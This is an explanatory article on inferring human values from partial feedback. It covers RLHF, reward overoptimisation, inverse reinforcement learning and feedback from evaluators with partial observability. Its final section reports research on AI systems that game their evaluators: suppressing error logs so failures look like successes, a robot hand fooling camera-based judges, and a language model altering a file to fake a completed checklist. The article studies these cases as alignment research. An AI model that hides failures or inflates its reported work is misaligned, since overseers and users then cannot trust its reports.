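# Steering AI systems toward human values under partial information

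## What a system can know about human values, and what "better than nothing" means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. This is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything they care about, so the people who direct a system give it only partial information, such as choices, ratings, corrections and instructions. Researchers study how well a system can infer human values from this information, and when acting on an imperfect guess is better than having no guess at all. They also study what control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots, can add to the design of these systems.

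*True value* is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the system serves, whether or not anyone can write those standards down. A *value model* is any representation of what people want that the system uses to choose between actions. A *proxy* is a value model that the system optimises but that differs from true value.

Suppose a family gives an AI assistant access to its accounts and lets it pay bills, switch suppliers and move money into savings. In the first month, the assistant makes twelve proposals. One parent approves nine, rejects three, and later complains about a grocery order. This parent is the *evaluator*, the person whose judgements serve as evidence about true value. The assistant concludes from these thirteen signals that the family wants lower bills, which is correct but incomplete.

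### Four defects of evidence

Thirteen signals are too few to distinguish a family that wants low bills from one that dislikes paperwork and approves whatever ends the conversation. More signals of the same sort may not be enough either. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback within one environment can be consistent with several value models. For example, if nobody in the family needs a dentist for a year, the system can't learn from that year what they would pay for one.

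The signals are also noisy. The parent taps "approve" instead of "reject" on a crowded train, and makes the opposite mistake the next week. Such errors go in both directions, so they average out with repetition. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) attribute many such mistakes to limited time, attention or care. They also cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77%, both among the people who label training data and between those people and the researchers. They object that current methods treat differences between evaluators as noise. Some of those differences probably aren't noise. If the other parent starts rejecting what the first one approves, the two may want different things.

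Bias shifts feedback in the same direction every time. Perhaps the parent finds money embarrassing and approves whatever shows the smallest total. A thousand more approvals would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion. Casper and colleagues give an example from language models, where annotators who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or empty answers. When many annotators share the error, hiring more of them does not remove it.

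Finally, the evaluator cannot see some facts. The assistant switches the home insurance, and the parent sees a lower premium but not the clause that removes flood cover. This is *partial observability*, in which a person or system sees only part of the state that determines the outcome. The parent may be judging soundly from what is on the screen. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, and the people judging it could not tell the difference.

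More data helps with scarcity and noise. Correcting for bias requires an accurate account of how the evaluator errs, and dealing with partial observability requires either an account of what the evaluator missed or an evaluator who can observe more.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists them. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the act is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

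| Kind of feedback | In the household | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A parent does one month's budget while the assistant records it | This plan beats the others the parent could have made | Takes effort, and fails where the parent lacks skill |
| Comparison | A parent picks one of two electricity tariffs | Which of the two is better | Leaves out by how much |
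| Rating | A parent gives the grocery order 4 out of 10 | An absolute level of approval | People use scales inconsistently |
| Correction | A parent moves €50 from savings back to food | A nearby plan that beats the assistant's | Takes effort, and covers only plans close to the original |
| Instruction | "Don't touch the holiday fund" | A whole class of acceptable plans | Depends on interpretation |

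*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and corrections. An instruction can imply more than its literal wording. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Praise and blame also need interpretation, because people tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected. For example, a parent who has come to expect little may praise a child for a mediocre month.

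Which kind of feedback is most informative depends on how much of it a system receives. In a simulated task, Larian and colleagues allowed five queries for each kind of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed the range of possible value models most, because each one rules out many alternatives, and emergency stops narrowed it least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were most informative, since they can eventually cover behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests, with demonstrations most useful early and comparisons later. However, the analysis by Larian and colleagues assumes a teacher who never errs, so it gives little evidence about whether the ranking holds with tired or biased people.

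### From choices to numbers

To learn from a choice, a system needs an assumption about how choices relate to value. The usual one is the *Boltzmann choice model*: people choose better options more often, but not always. If v(c) is the value of option c, then

P(choose c) = exp(β · v(c)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. The number β expresses reliability. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

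P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (v(A) − v(B)))).

If the parent chooses the cheaper tariff in 73% of similar cases, then β · (v(A) − v(B)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. With β = 1, the cheaper tariff is worth about 1 unit more than the other. The gap would be about 2.2 if the parent chose the cheaper tariff 90% of the time, and zero if the parent chose each equally often.

The data determine only the product of β and the gap. If an evaluator with β = 2 chooses the cheaper tariff 73% of the time, they see half the difference in value that an evaluator with β = 1 would see when choosing it equally often. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careful person with weak ones.

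The model also shows why noise and bias need different treatment. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the cheap tariff is worth 1 more to the family or that it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, seeing the parent choose the cheap tariff once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and seeing it three times in a row raises it to 95%. The probability rises just as fast if the parent is picking small totals out of embarrassment.

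Comparisons can mislead even without any such habit. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always recognises options of type A as worth 1, but scores options of type B as 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks their merit in the other 60%, scoring them as 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would place A about 0.4 ahead, although B averages 3 more on the evaluator's own scores.

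### Training on human judgements, and optimisation pressure

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies these ideas to large AI systems, especially language models. Casper and colleagues describe it in three steps.

1. People judge samples of the system's output, most often by picking the better of two answers.
2. Engineers train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, to reproduce those judgements. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, give the usual training target for comparisons: minimise the average of −ln P(preferred over rejected), with P from the Bradley–Terry formula at β = 1. If the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31.
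3. Further training adjusts the system so that its outputs score well, usually with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour.

A reward model is the most common value model for language models. It is trained on records of what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them, so in practice it is a proxy.

How much that matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how far the system moves from its starting behaviour in search of a higher score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for an idealised optimiser. At zero power, the probabilities of outcomes don't change. As power grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on outcomes that score close to the maximum. For example, an assistant that looks at two insurance offers applies little pressure,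 but one that searches ten thousand will find the offer whose low price hides the most drawbacks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For a system that drafts n answers and keeps the one with the top score, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than drafting and selecting does for a similar gain.

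The amount of evidence limits how much pressure is worth applying. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the starting system cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that suit a given request. With pM = 10 the evidence caps the gain at about 2.5σ, and with pM = 1,000 at about 3.9σ. A hundred times the evidence raises the ceiling by a little over half. In the smaller case, divergence beyond about 3 cannot raise it at all and brings the risk of *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls.

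### Better than what?

Jeon and colleagues caution that a system with a wrong model of the person may do more harm than good, because it may infer a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand. Judging whether a value model does harm or good requires a *baseline*, the alternative it is compared with. Someone who claims that an imperfect value model is better than none could be comparing it with any of four baselines.

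One standard for "better than nothing" is the world left as it is, which can mean either the state when the system started or the state the world would have reached if the system had never acted. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects the starting state as a standard because it gives a system reason to undo changes other people make. For the family, the sensible comparison is with what this year's accounts would have looked like without the assistant, including price rises. Nobody can know that exactly. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, handles the uncertainty by comparing against a range of outcomes without the system's actions.

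Another baseline is an untuned system, which has the same abilities but has received none of the feedback. Experiments on reward models commonly use this baseline. Gao and colleagues set the starting system's average score to zero, and Aouad and colleagues define gain as the improvement over the starting system. A system that pursues an unrelated goal is a harsher test of whether a little knowledge of human values is worth having, because it acts with purpose but has learned nothing about the people around it.

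The last baseline is people acting without the system, which theory can easily leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that the human can change the world only through the robot. Their results therefore compare the robot with the starting state and don't show whether people would have done better alone.

Some invented figures for the family show how much the choice matters. Each figure is the true value in euros per year, compared with leaving the accounts untouched.

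| Who manages the budget, and how | True value |
|---|---|
| Nobody: existing payments continue | 0 |
| Assistant without the family's feedback: cancels duplicate subscriptions | +100 |
| Assistant with an unrelated goal: collects airline points on a card with a fee | −40 |
| The parents: save €350, at the cost of evenings worth €100 to them | +250 |
| Assistant that minimises bills, under light pressure: saves €400, drops cover worth €220 | +180 |
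| Assistant that minimises bills, under heavy pressure: saves €900, strips out things worth €1,000 | −100 |

Under light pressure, the bill-cutting assistant beats every alternative except the parents managing alone. Under heavy pressure, with the same value model, it loses to all four baselines, including the collector of airline points, which wastes a card fee but has no reason to touch the insurance or the music lessons. If the parents never find a free evening, managing alone is worth 0, and the lightly optimised assistant becomes the best option in the table.

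### Open and closed loops

The family can also change how it supervises. In an *open loop*, someone sets the objective once and the system pursues it without further correction. For example, the family says "cut the bills" in January and no one checks again until December. In a *closed loop*, someone or something observes the results and uses them to correct the system's actions or its objective. If food spending runs over plan, for instance, the assistant can correct its actions by trimming next week's order. Engineers call a device that does this a regulator. The parents correct the objective when they notice that the music lessons have been cut and add them to the list of things to keep.

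Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare a robot that optimises one incomplete objective forever with a robot whose objective the human revises at regular intervals. In their model, under certain conditions, only the second robot leaves the human better off than at the start. RLHF can use either a fixed objective or a revised one. Casper and colleagues note that in practice developers often run the steps one after another, then collect fresh judgements after some training. If they wait too long, the system drifts into behaviour on which the reward model is unreliable.

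When a system learns from feedback on its own outputs, it shapes the evidence it learns from. According to Casper and colleagues, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the outputs people judge, while features it underrates disappear. Errors can then build up, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the system stops producing varied alternatives. For example, an assistant that has stopped proposing the more expensive insurance won't find out that the parents would have chosen it.

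People can also correct only the mistakes they observe. If the parents reviewed the bills every month, they would notice the missing music lessons within weeks. But the lower insurance premium would look like a success each month, and they would learn about the missing flood cover only when they filed a claim.

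## Inferring what people want from what they do

A few approvals and rejections leave much of what a family wants unknown. Even if the assistant had watched one of the parents for years and could predict what that parent would do in any situation, it would still need a way to infer the parent's values from that behavior.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The system then searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The resulting reward function is a value model. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for optimal behaviour, where no other policy would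 earn more reward.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to two aims: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent an objective. For the second aim, a reward function has an advantage over a record of behaviour because it can carry over to new situations. For example, an assistant that has learned why a parent picked last year's electricity tariff can judge tariffs introduced since.

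Even optimal behaviour is compatible with many reward functions, including one that gives zero to everything and so makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, early methods picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. More of it disappears if the observer can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a further ambiguity that arises because real people do not behave optimally, and that may remain however many environments are observed.

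### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the parent passes a buffet every afternoon and always takes cake instead of fruit. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit this behavior.

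| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational person who likes cake | Takes the option with the highest reward | +1 | 0 | Offering cake |
| An anti-rational person who dislikes cake | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keeping cake away |
| An indifferent person with a fixed habit | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing on the buffet matters |

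Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simply to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Changing the price of cake wouldn't reveal whether the parent loves or hates it. Suppose the buffet starts charging for cake while fruit stays free, and the parent takes cake when it costs €1 but fruit when cake costs €5. A rational person who values cake at 3 and each euro spent at −1 would do this, because the cake comes to +2 at the low price and −2 at the high one, while fruit is always 0. An anti-rational person who values cake at −3 and each euro spent at +1 would make the same choices, because the cake comes to −2 and then +2, and this person picks the option with the lower value.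 Reversing the planner and the reward function together always leaves the choices unchanged, so any test result that fits the cake lover also fits the cake hater.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes imitating a person from finding out what the person wants. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour is enough for imitation, and engineers have successfully used inverse reinforcement learning to predict the paths of vehicles. An assistant that serves the parent needs the right row of the table because it has to know what the parent wants.

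### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most people would reject the cake-hater explanation as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann test that instinct by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its program.

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the parent's behaviour, so any pair that fits the behaviour contains a description of it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. All three rows of the table come close to this minimum. The indifferent person's pair is the behaviour program plus an instruction to ignore rewards. The rational person's pair is the same program plus a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. The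 anti-rational person's pair is the rational person's pair with two minus signs added.

Applied consistently, the "rational" version is also absurd, because it implies that a parent who forgets a dentist's appointment wanted to miss it. A realistic explanation has to separate mistakes from wishes, and that takes extra information. Suppose, for illustration, that the three simple explanations take 10,020 bits each and the realistic one takes 10,500. The realistic one then starts out 2⁴⁸⁰ times less likely than each of the others. Since all four predict the same behaviour, observing the parent cannot change those odds.

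Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the simple explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language where operations such as finding a maximum or flipping a sign take little code. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a realistic explanation is much longer, because human judgement involves so much detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, the realistic explanation is only about as simple as its mirror image, in which the planner is reversed and everything the parent values counts as bad.

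### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant's *regret* is how much less value its policy achieves than the best possible policy under the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

The buffet example shows where the half comes from. Rewards run from −1 to +1. If the parent values cake at +1 and fruit at −1, an assistant that always serves fruit has a regret of 2, the maximum possible. An assistant that always serves cake has the same regret if the values are reversed. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other mixture has a lower worst-case expected regret.

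Regret is measured against an assistant that fully knows the parent's values. An assistant that had never observed the parent would have the same regret bound, so without assumptions about the planner (how the parent's values lead to choices), years of observation guarantee no improvement. The bound covers the worst case, which includes people who reliably choose what they hate, and does not estimate how often an assistant would misjudge an ordinary parent.

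### Assumptions about the person

People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, when someone chooses cake, an observer who assumes that people usually choose what they like can reject the explanation that the person hates cake. An observer who also assumes that people care what they eat can reject the explanation that the person chose it only out of habit.

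An assumption can also concern how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice holds a poker hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she expects to win and presumably wants the money. If she goes by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and may be trying to flatter him. Her call therefore fits opposite values, depending on what she believes about her chances. An observer could distinguish these cases by looking at how she reasons, but only if the observer knows which part of her thinking is about the cards and which part is about Bob. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the same difficulty for AI systems. Because an observer can only partly infer a system's model of the world from its behaviour, the paper examines which actions remain possible when the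 environment changes.

Ideally a system would learn how people err instead of relying on someone to specify it. Researchers have had some success inferring particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that an earlier attempt to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks had difficulty without prior knowledge. In practice someone usually assumes a model of how people choose, most often the Boltzmann model, and the assumption is never exactly right.

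### Noise and bias

A wrong assumption about noise can be fairly harmless. An assistant that assumes β = 1 infers a value gap of about 1 from the parent's 73% preference for the cheaper tariff. If the parent is less careful than that and β is really 0.25, the true gap is about 1 / 0.25 = 4. The assistant underestimates the gap by a factor of four but still identifies the better tariff. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a system with unlimited data in a known environment still ranks every policy correctly if it assumes the Boltzmann model with the wrong β. A wrong β is the only error about the person's behaviour for which they can guarantee a correct full ranking.

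The guarantee requires a single β for all of the person's choices. Suppose the parent chooses tariffs carelessly, with β = 0.25, but food carefully, with β = 1, and picks the better vegetable box 88% of the time. The true gaps are 4 for the tariff and 2 for the vegetables. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 1 and 2, so if the family can have only one of the two improvements, it chooses the vegetables when the tariff would be the larger improvement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robotics. The robot asks for extra demonstrations that take account of features the person had neglected. It then fits one reward function to the original and extra demonstrations, using a different reliability value for each set.

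A bias can reverse the ranking the assistant infers. Suppose full insurance is worth 1 more to the parent than the cheap policy, but embarrassment about money adds 2 to the appeal of the smaller bill. With β = 1, the parent picks the cheap policy 73% of the time, the same percentage as before, so the assistant again infers a gap of 1, but in the wrong direction. If embarrassment had added only 0.5, the parent would have picked full insurance 62% of the time and the assistant would have got the ranking right.

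Skalse and Abate identify exactly when a system that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the best policy. In every situation, the person must take the best action more often than any worse one. The person must also take every action at least occasionally, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition. A system that assumes people never make mistakes cannot guarantee finding the best policy if they make any.

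An observer who doesn't account for a person's short-sightedness can misjudge what that person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a person on a grid who plans at most four steps ahead. The person walks to a nearby reward because the more distant one is beyond the planning horizon. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Across randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation, accuracy varied between kinds of irrationality when the observer knew which kind it was dealing with, but assuming the Boltzmann model reduced accuracy far more. Some kinds made inference easier once the observer knew about them.

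Standard error estimates do not show whether the assumed model of how people choose is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from limited data, but those bounds depend on such a model. If the model is wrong, the method still converges on a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

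Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this, in both cases measuring the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward parameters are inferred with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This holds even though every recorded action is the one that person was most likely to take. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In their illustration,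 someone choosing a number between 0 and 1 prefers low numbers but overvalues a tiny interval around the one recorded action by a factor of a billion, so the observer infers a preference for high numbers. A real person is unlikely to have biases that match a dataset in this way.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If the real and assumed behaviour both satisfy it with a constant c, then

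expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

where the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The condition can fail in quite ordinary tasks, and Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid as a counterexample. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity of the cake example.

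For larger errors, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence when a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. They represent short-sightedness with the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to the next period's reward relative to this one's. Their test grids have five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and an assumed discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real factor is 0.90, the limit on the divergence is 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.08 / (0.02 × 0.10) = 1,200. The observer considers only goal rewards between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 even without the theorem. The theorem gives a tighter limit than 9 only if c is above about 270.

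The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people on three grids where 30% of moves did not go as intended. The simulated people were either short-sighted or underestimated that risk. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, where the observer had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded actions. In both settings, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true for simulated players who were still learning the game. Most earlier methods assume that a person's policy stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption.

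Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards that policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to human play. This is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown number and varied the model in only one direction, from near-optimal play towards the average of the ten players.

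Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure success, because two reward functions can have nearly identical values and still rank policies in opposite orders. They use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. They prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, such as the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed behaviour changes even slightly.

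This can happen when people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, a parent who values one jam 0.001 more than another picks it 50.025% of the time, and a parent who values it 0.001 less picks it 49.975% of the time. Even a million choices would not reliably tell these parents apart, although their rankings are opposite. Because the distance ignores scale, confusing them counts as the largest possible error, even though the parents would hardly notice it.

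Their result on discount factors is harder to dismiss. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. Suppose the parent doesn't care whether a savings account is open and has a discount factor of 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer can explain the indifference with a reward of 910 for opening the account, a penalty of 90 for each period it stays open and a penalty of 1,000 for closing it. At 0.91 these cancel, since the penalty for closing the account a period later is worth 1,000 × 0.91 = 910 when the account is opened. At the parent's real factor it is worth only 900, so an assistant that planned with this reward function and the correct factor would gain 10 by opening and closing the account for no reason. Multiplying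 all three figures by 100 raises the imaginary gain to 1,000, which could outweigh everything the parent does care about. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for an observer who is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

These theorems are consistent with the experiments. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so one bad pair defeats it, and they acknowledge that inference might still work for most. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the observer already knew everything about the reward function except one number, so it could not infer imaginary gains from opening and closing accounts. An assistant that must learn a family's values from scratch is closer to the situation in the theorems.

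Narrowing the set of possible values can restore some of the lost guarantees. An observer can identify the reward function exactly if they know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation, a recent condition that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to van der Laan and colleagues (2026). For the family, that policy could be to leave every account as it is. Keeping the savings account open would then have a reward of zero, which rules out the charge of 90 per period and so the imaginary gain. The condition does not correct a wrong model of how the parent chooses. Any such restriction must also leave the family's real values among the possibilities. An observer who assumes that the parents care only about money and food will explain every choice in those terms, even continuing to pay for music lessons.

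## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A parent who chooses perfectly given what they believe can still mislead an assistant if they are wrong about what it did. If the parent approves the cheaper home insurance without knowing that it lacks flood cover, their approval is a sensible judgement of the policy they think the assistant chose, which includes flood cover.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models what RLHF does with approval from an evaluator who sees only a record of the system's work, such as a log file or a bank statement, while the system observes everything. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT users, who can click thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages behind an answer.

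### What training maximises

Let G(s) be the true value of some behaviour s, and O(s) the record it leaves. Several behaviours can leave the same record. The evaluator therefore forms a belief B, which gives each behaviour s′ a probability in light of the record. The value the evaluator believes the system achieved is the average under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

The evaluator compares records by these believed values, following the Boltzmann choice model. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen the behaviour itself. With unlimited comparisons, its reward model therefore assigns G_obs(s) to each behaviour, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Further training then optimises the policy for average believed value, J_obs, but the evaluator wants to maximise average true value, J. If the record shows everything, J_obs and J are the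 same.

This derivation assumes that each behaviour always leaves the same record, and that the evaluator has no biases and calculates averages correctly. Any failure therefore comes from missing information. The same conclusion holds for direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

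The evaluator may overestimate or underestimate the value of any behaviour. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything a policy does, then define two failures relative to a reference policy.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the system's work by more than under the reference policy, and the believed value is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the work by less than under the reference policy, but the true value is lower.

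Deceptive inflation is making work look better than it is. It requires only training that rewards creating false beliefs, not an intention to deceive. Overjustification is wasting effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The adviser is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

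They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from how the averages add up:

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

The policy that RLHF selects has a lower true value than the best policy, but the people giving feedback believe its value is higher. They must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

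### Three systems and three evaluators

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. System A succeeds 80% of the time and reports its failures. System B succeeds 60% of the time and always leaves a clean record. System C works like A but attaches proof to every success, and producing the proof subtracts 0.1 in value. The table shows how three evaluators would rate them on average.

| System | True value | Evaluator who trusts clean records | Evaluator who gives any unproven clean record a 60% chance of being real | Evaluator who knows each system's habits |
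|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reports failures | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| B: always a clean record | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: proves its successes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The trusting evaluator rates B highest. This is deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates B's value by 0.4, believing it is 0.2 higher than A's when it is actually 0.2 lower. The evaluator who doubts every clean record rates C highest. This is overjustification because C avoids the 0.32 by which this evaluator underestimates A, but its true value is 0.08 lower than A's.

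An evaluator who is suspicious of all records still won't rank A above B, because B gets whatever credit a clean record earns every time, and A gets it only 80% of the time. Only an evaluator who knows which system produced the record, and how that system behaves, ranks all three correctly. Lang and colleagues confirm that, in general, believed and true value coincide if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons ideally about its consequences. They call that case unrealistic, since an evaluator who already knew how often each system succeeds would hardly need the records.

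### The software installation

Lang and colleagues' main example is a system that installs software on a user's computer. Installing the first package always works and is worth 1. The system can then stop or try a second package, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. A failure normally leaves an error message in the log, but the system can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. In their tests, hiding a failure subtracts another 1 from the user's total.

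An evaluator who sees no mention of the second package has to guess whether the system tried to install it. The table shows two settings. When the second package installs half the time, the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. When it installs 10% of the time, the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| What the system does | True value, first setting | Believed value, first setting | True value, second setting | Believed value, second setting |
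|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first package | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries it with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, RLHF teaches the system to suppress errors. Half the time, the installation succeeds and the log shows it. The other half of the time, it fails, the log shows nothing, and the evaluator believes the result is worth −2 when it is really worth −5. A failure with a visible error would have scored −4.

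Suppression no longer helps once the evaluator rates silence as worse than an admitted failure, which here requires a suspicion above 5/6. If hiding a failure harms the user by r more than admitting it, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so the evaluator can be less suspicious and still deter hiding when it does more harm.

The second setting is past that threshold. The best policy is to stop after the first package, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator thinks is probably a cover-up. RLHF therefore teaches the system to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that it hid nothing. When the chance of success is below one third, ordinary RLHF doesn't lead to the best policy in this example, however suspicious the evaluator is.

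Lang and colleagues' theorem compares the trained system with the best possible one, which is a demanding baseline. Leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. By comparison, the error-hiding system in the first setting still does well, at 3, but the overjustifying system in the second setting is worse than doing nothing, at −2.5.

They tested the prediction by training on the choices of a simulated evaluator. When installation had a 50% chance of success, the system switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicted. In a companion example, a successful installation is silent unless the system produces a long log that the user doesn't want. An evaluator who assumes that silence means success teaches the system to skip the installation, and one who assumes the opposite teaches it to produce the long log. The results in this example matched the theory in all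 but four of the settings they tried.

These are tests of a calculation, with a handful of possible behaviours and no real people. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite experiments closer to practice. In one, a language model altered a file to make a simulated evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist. In another, language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

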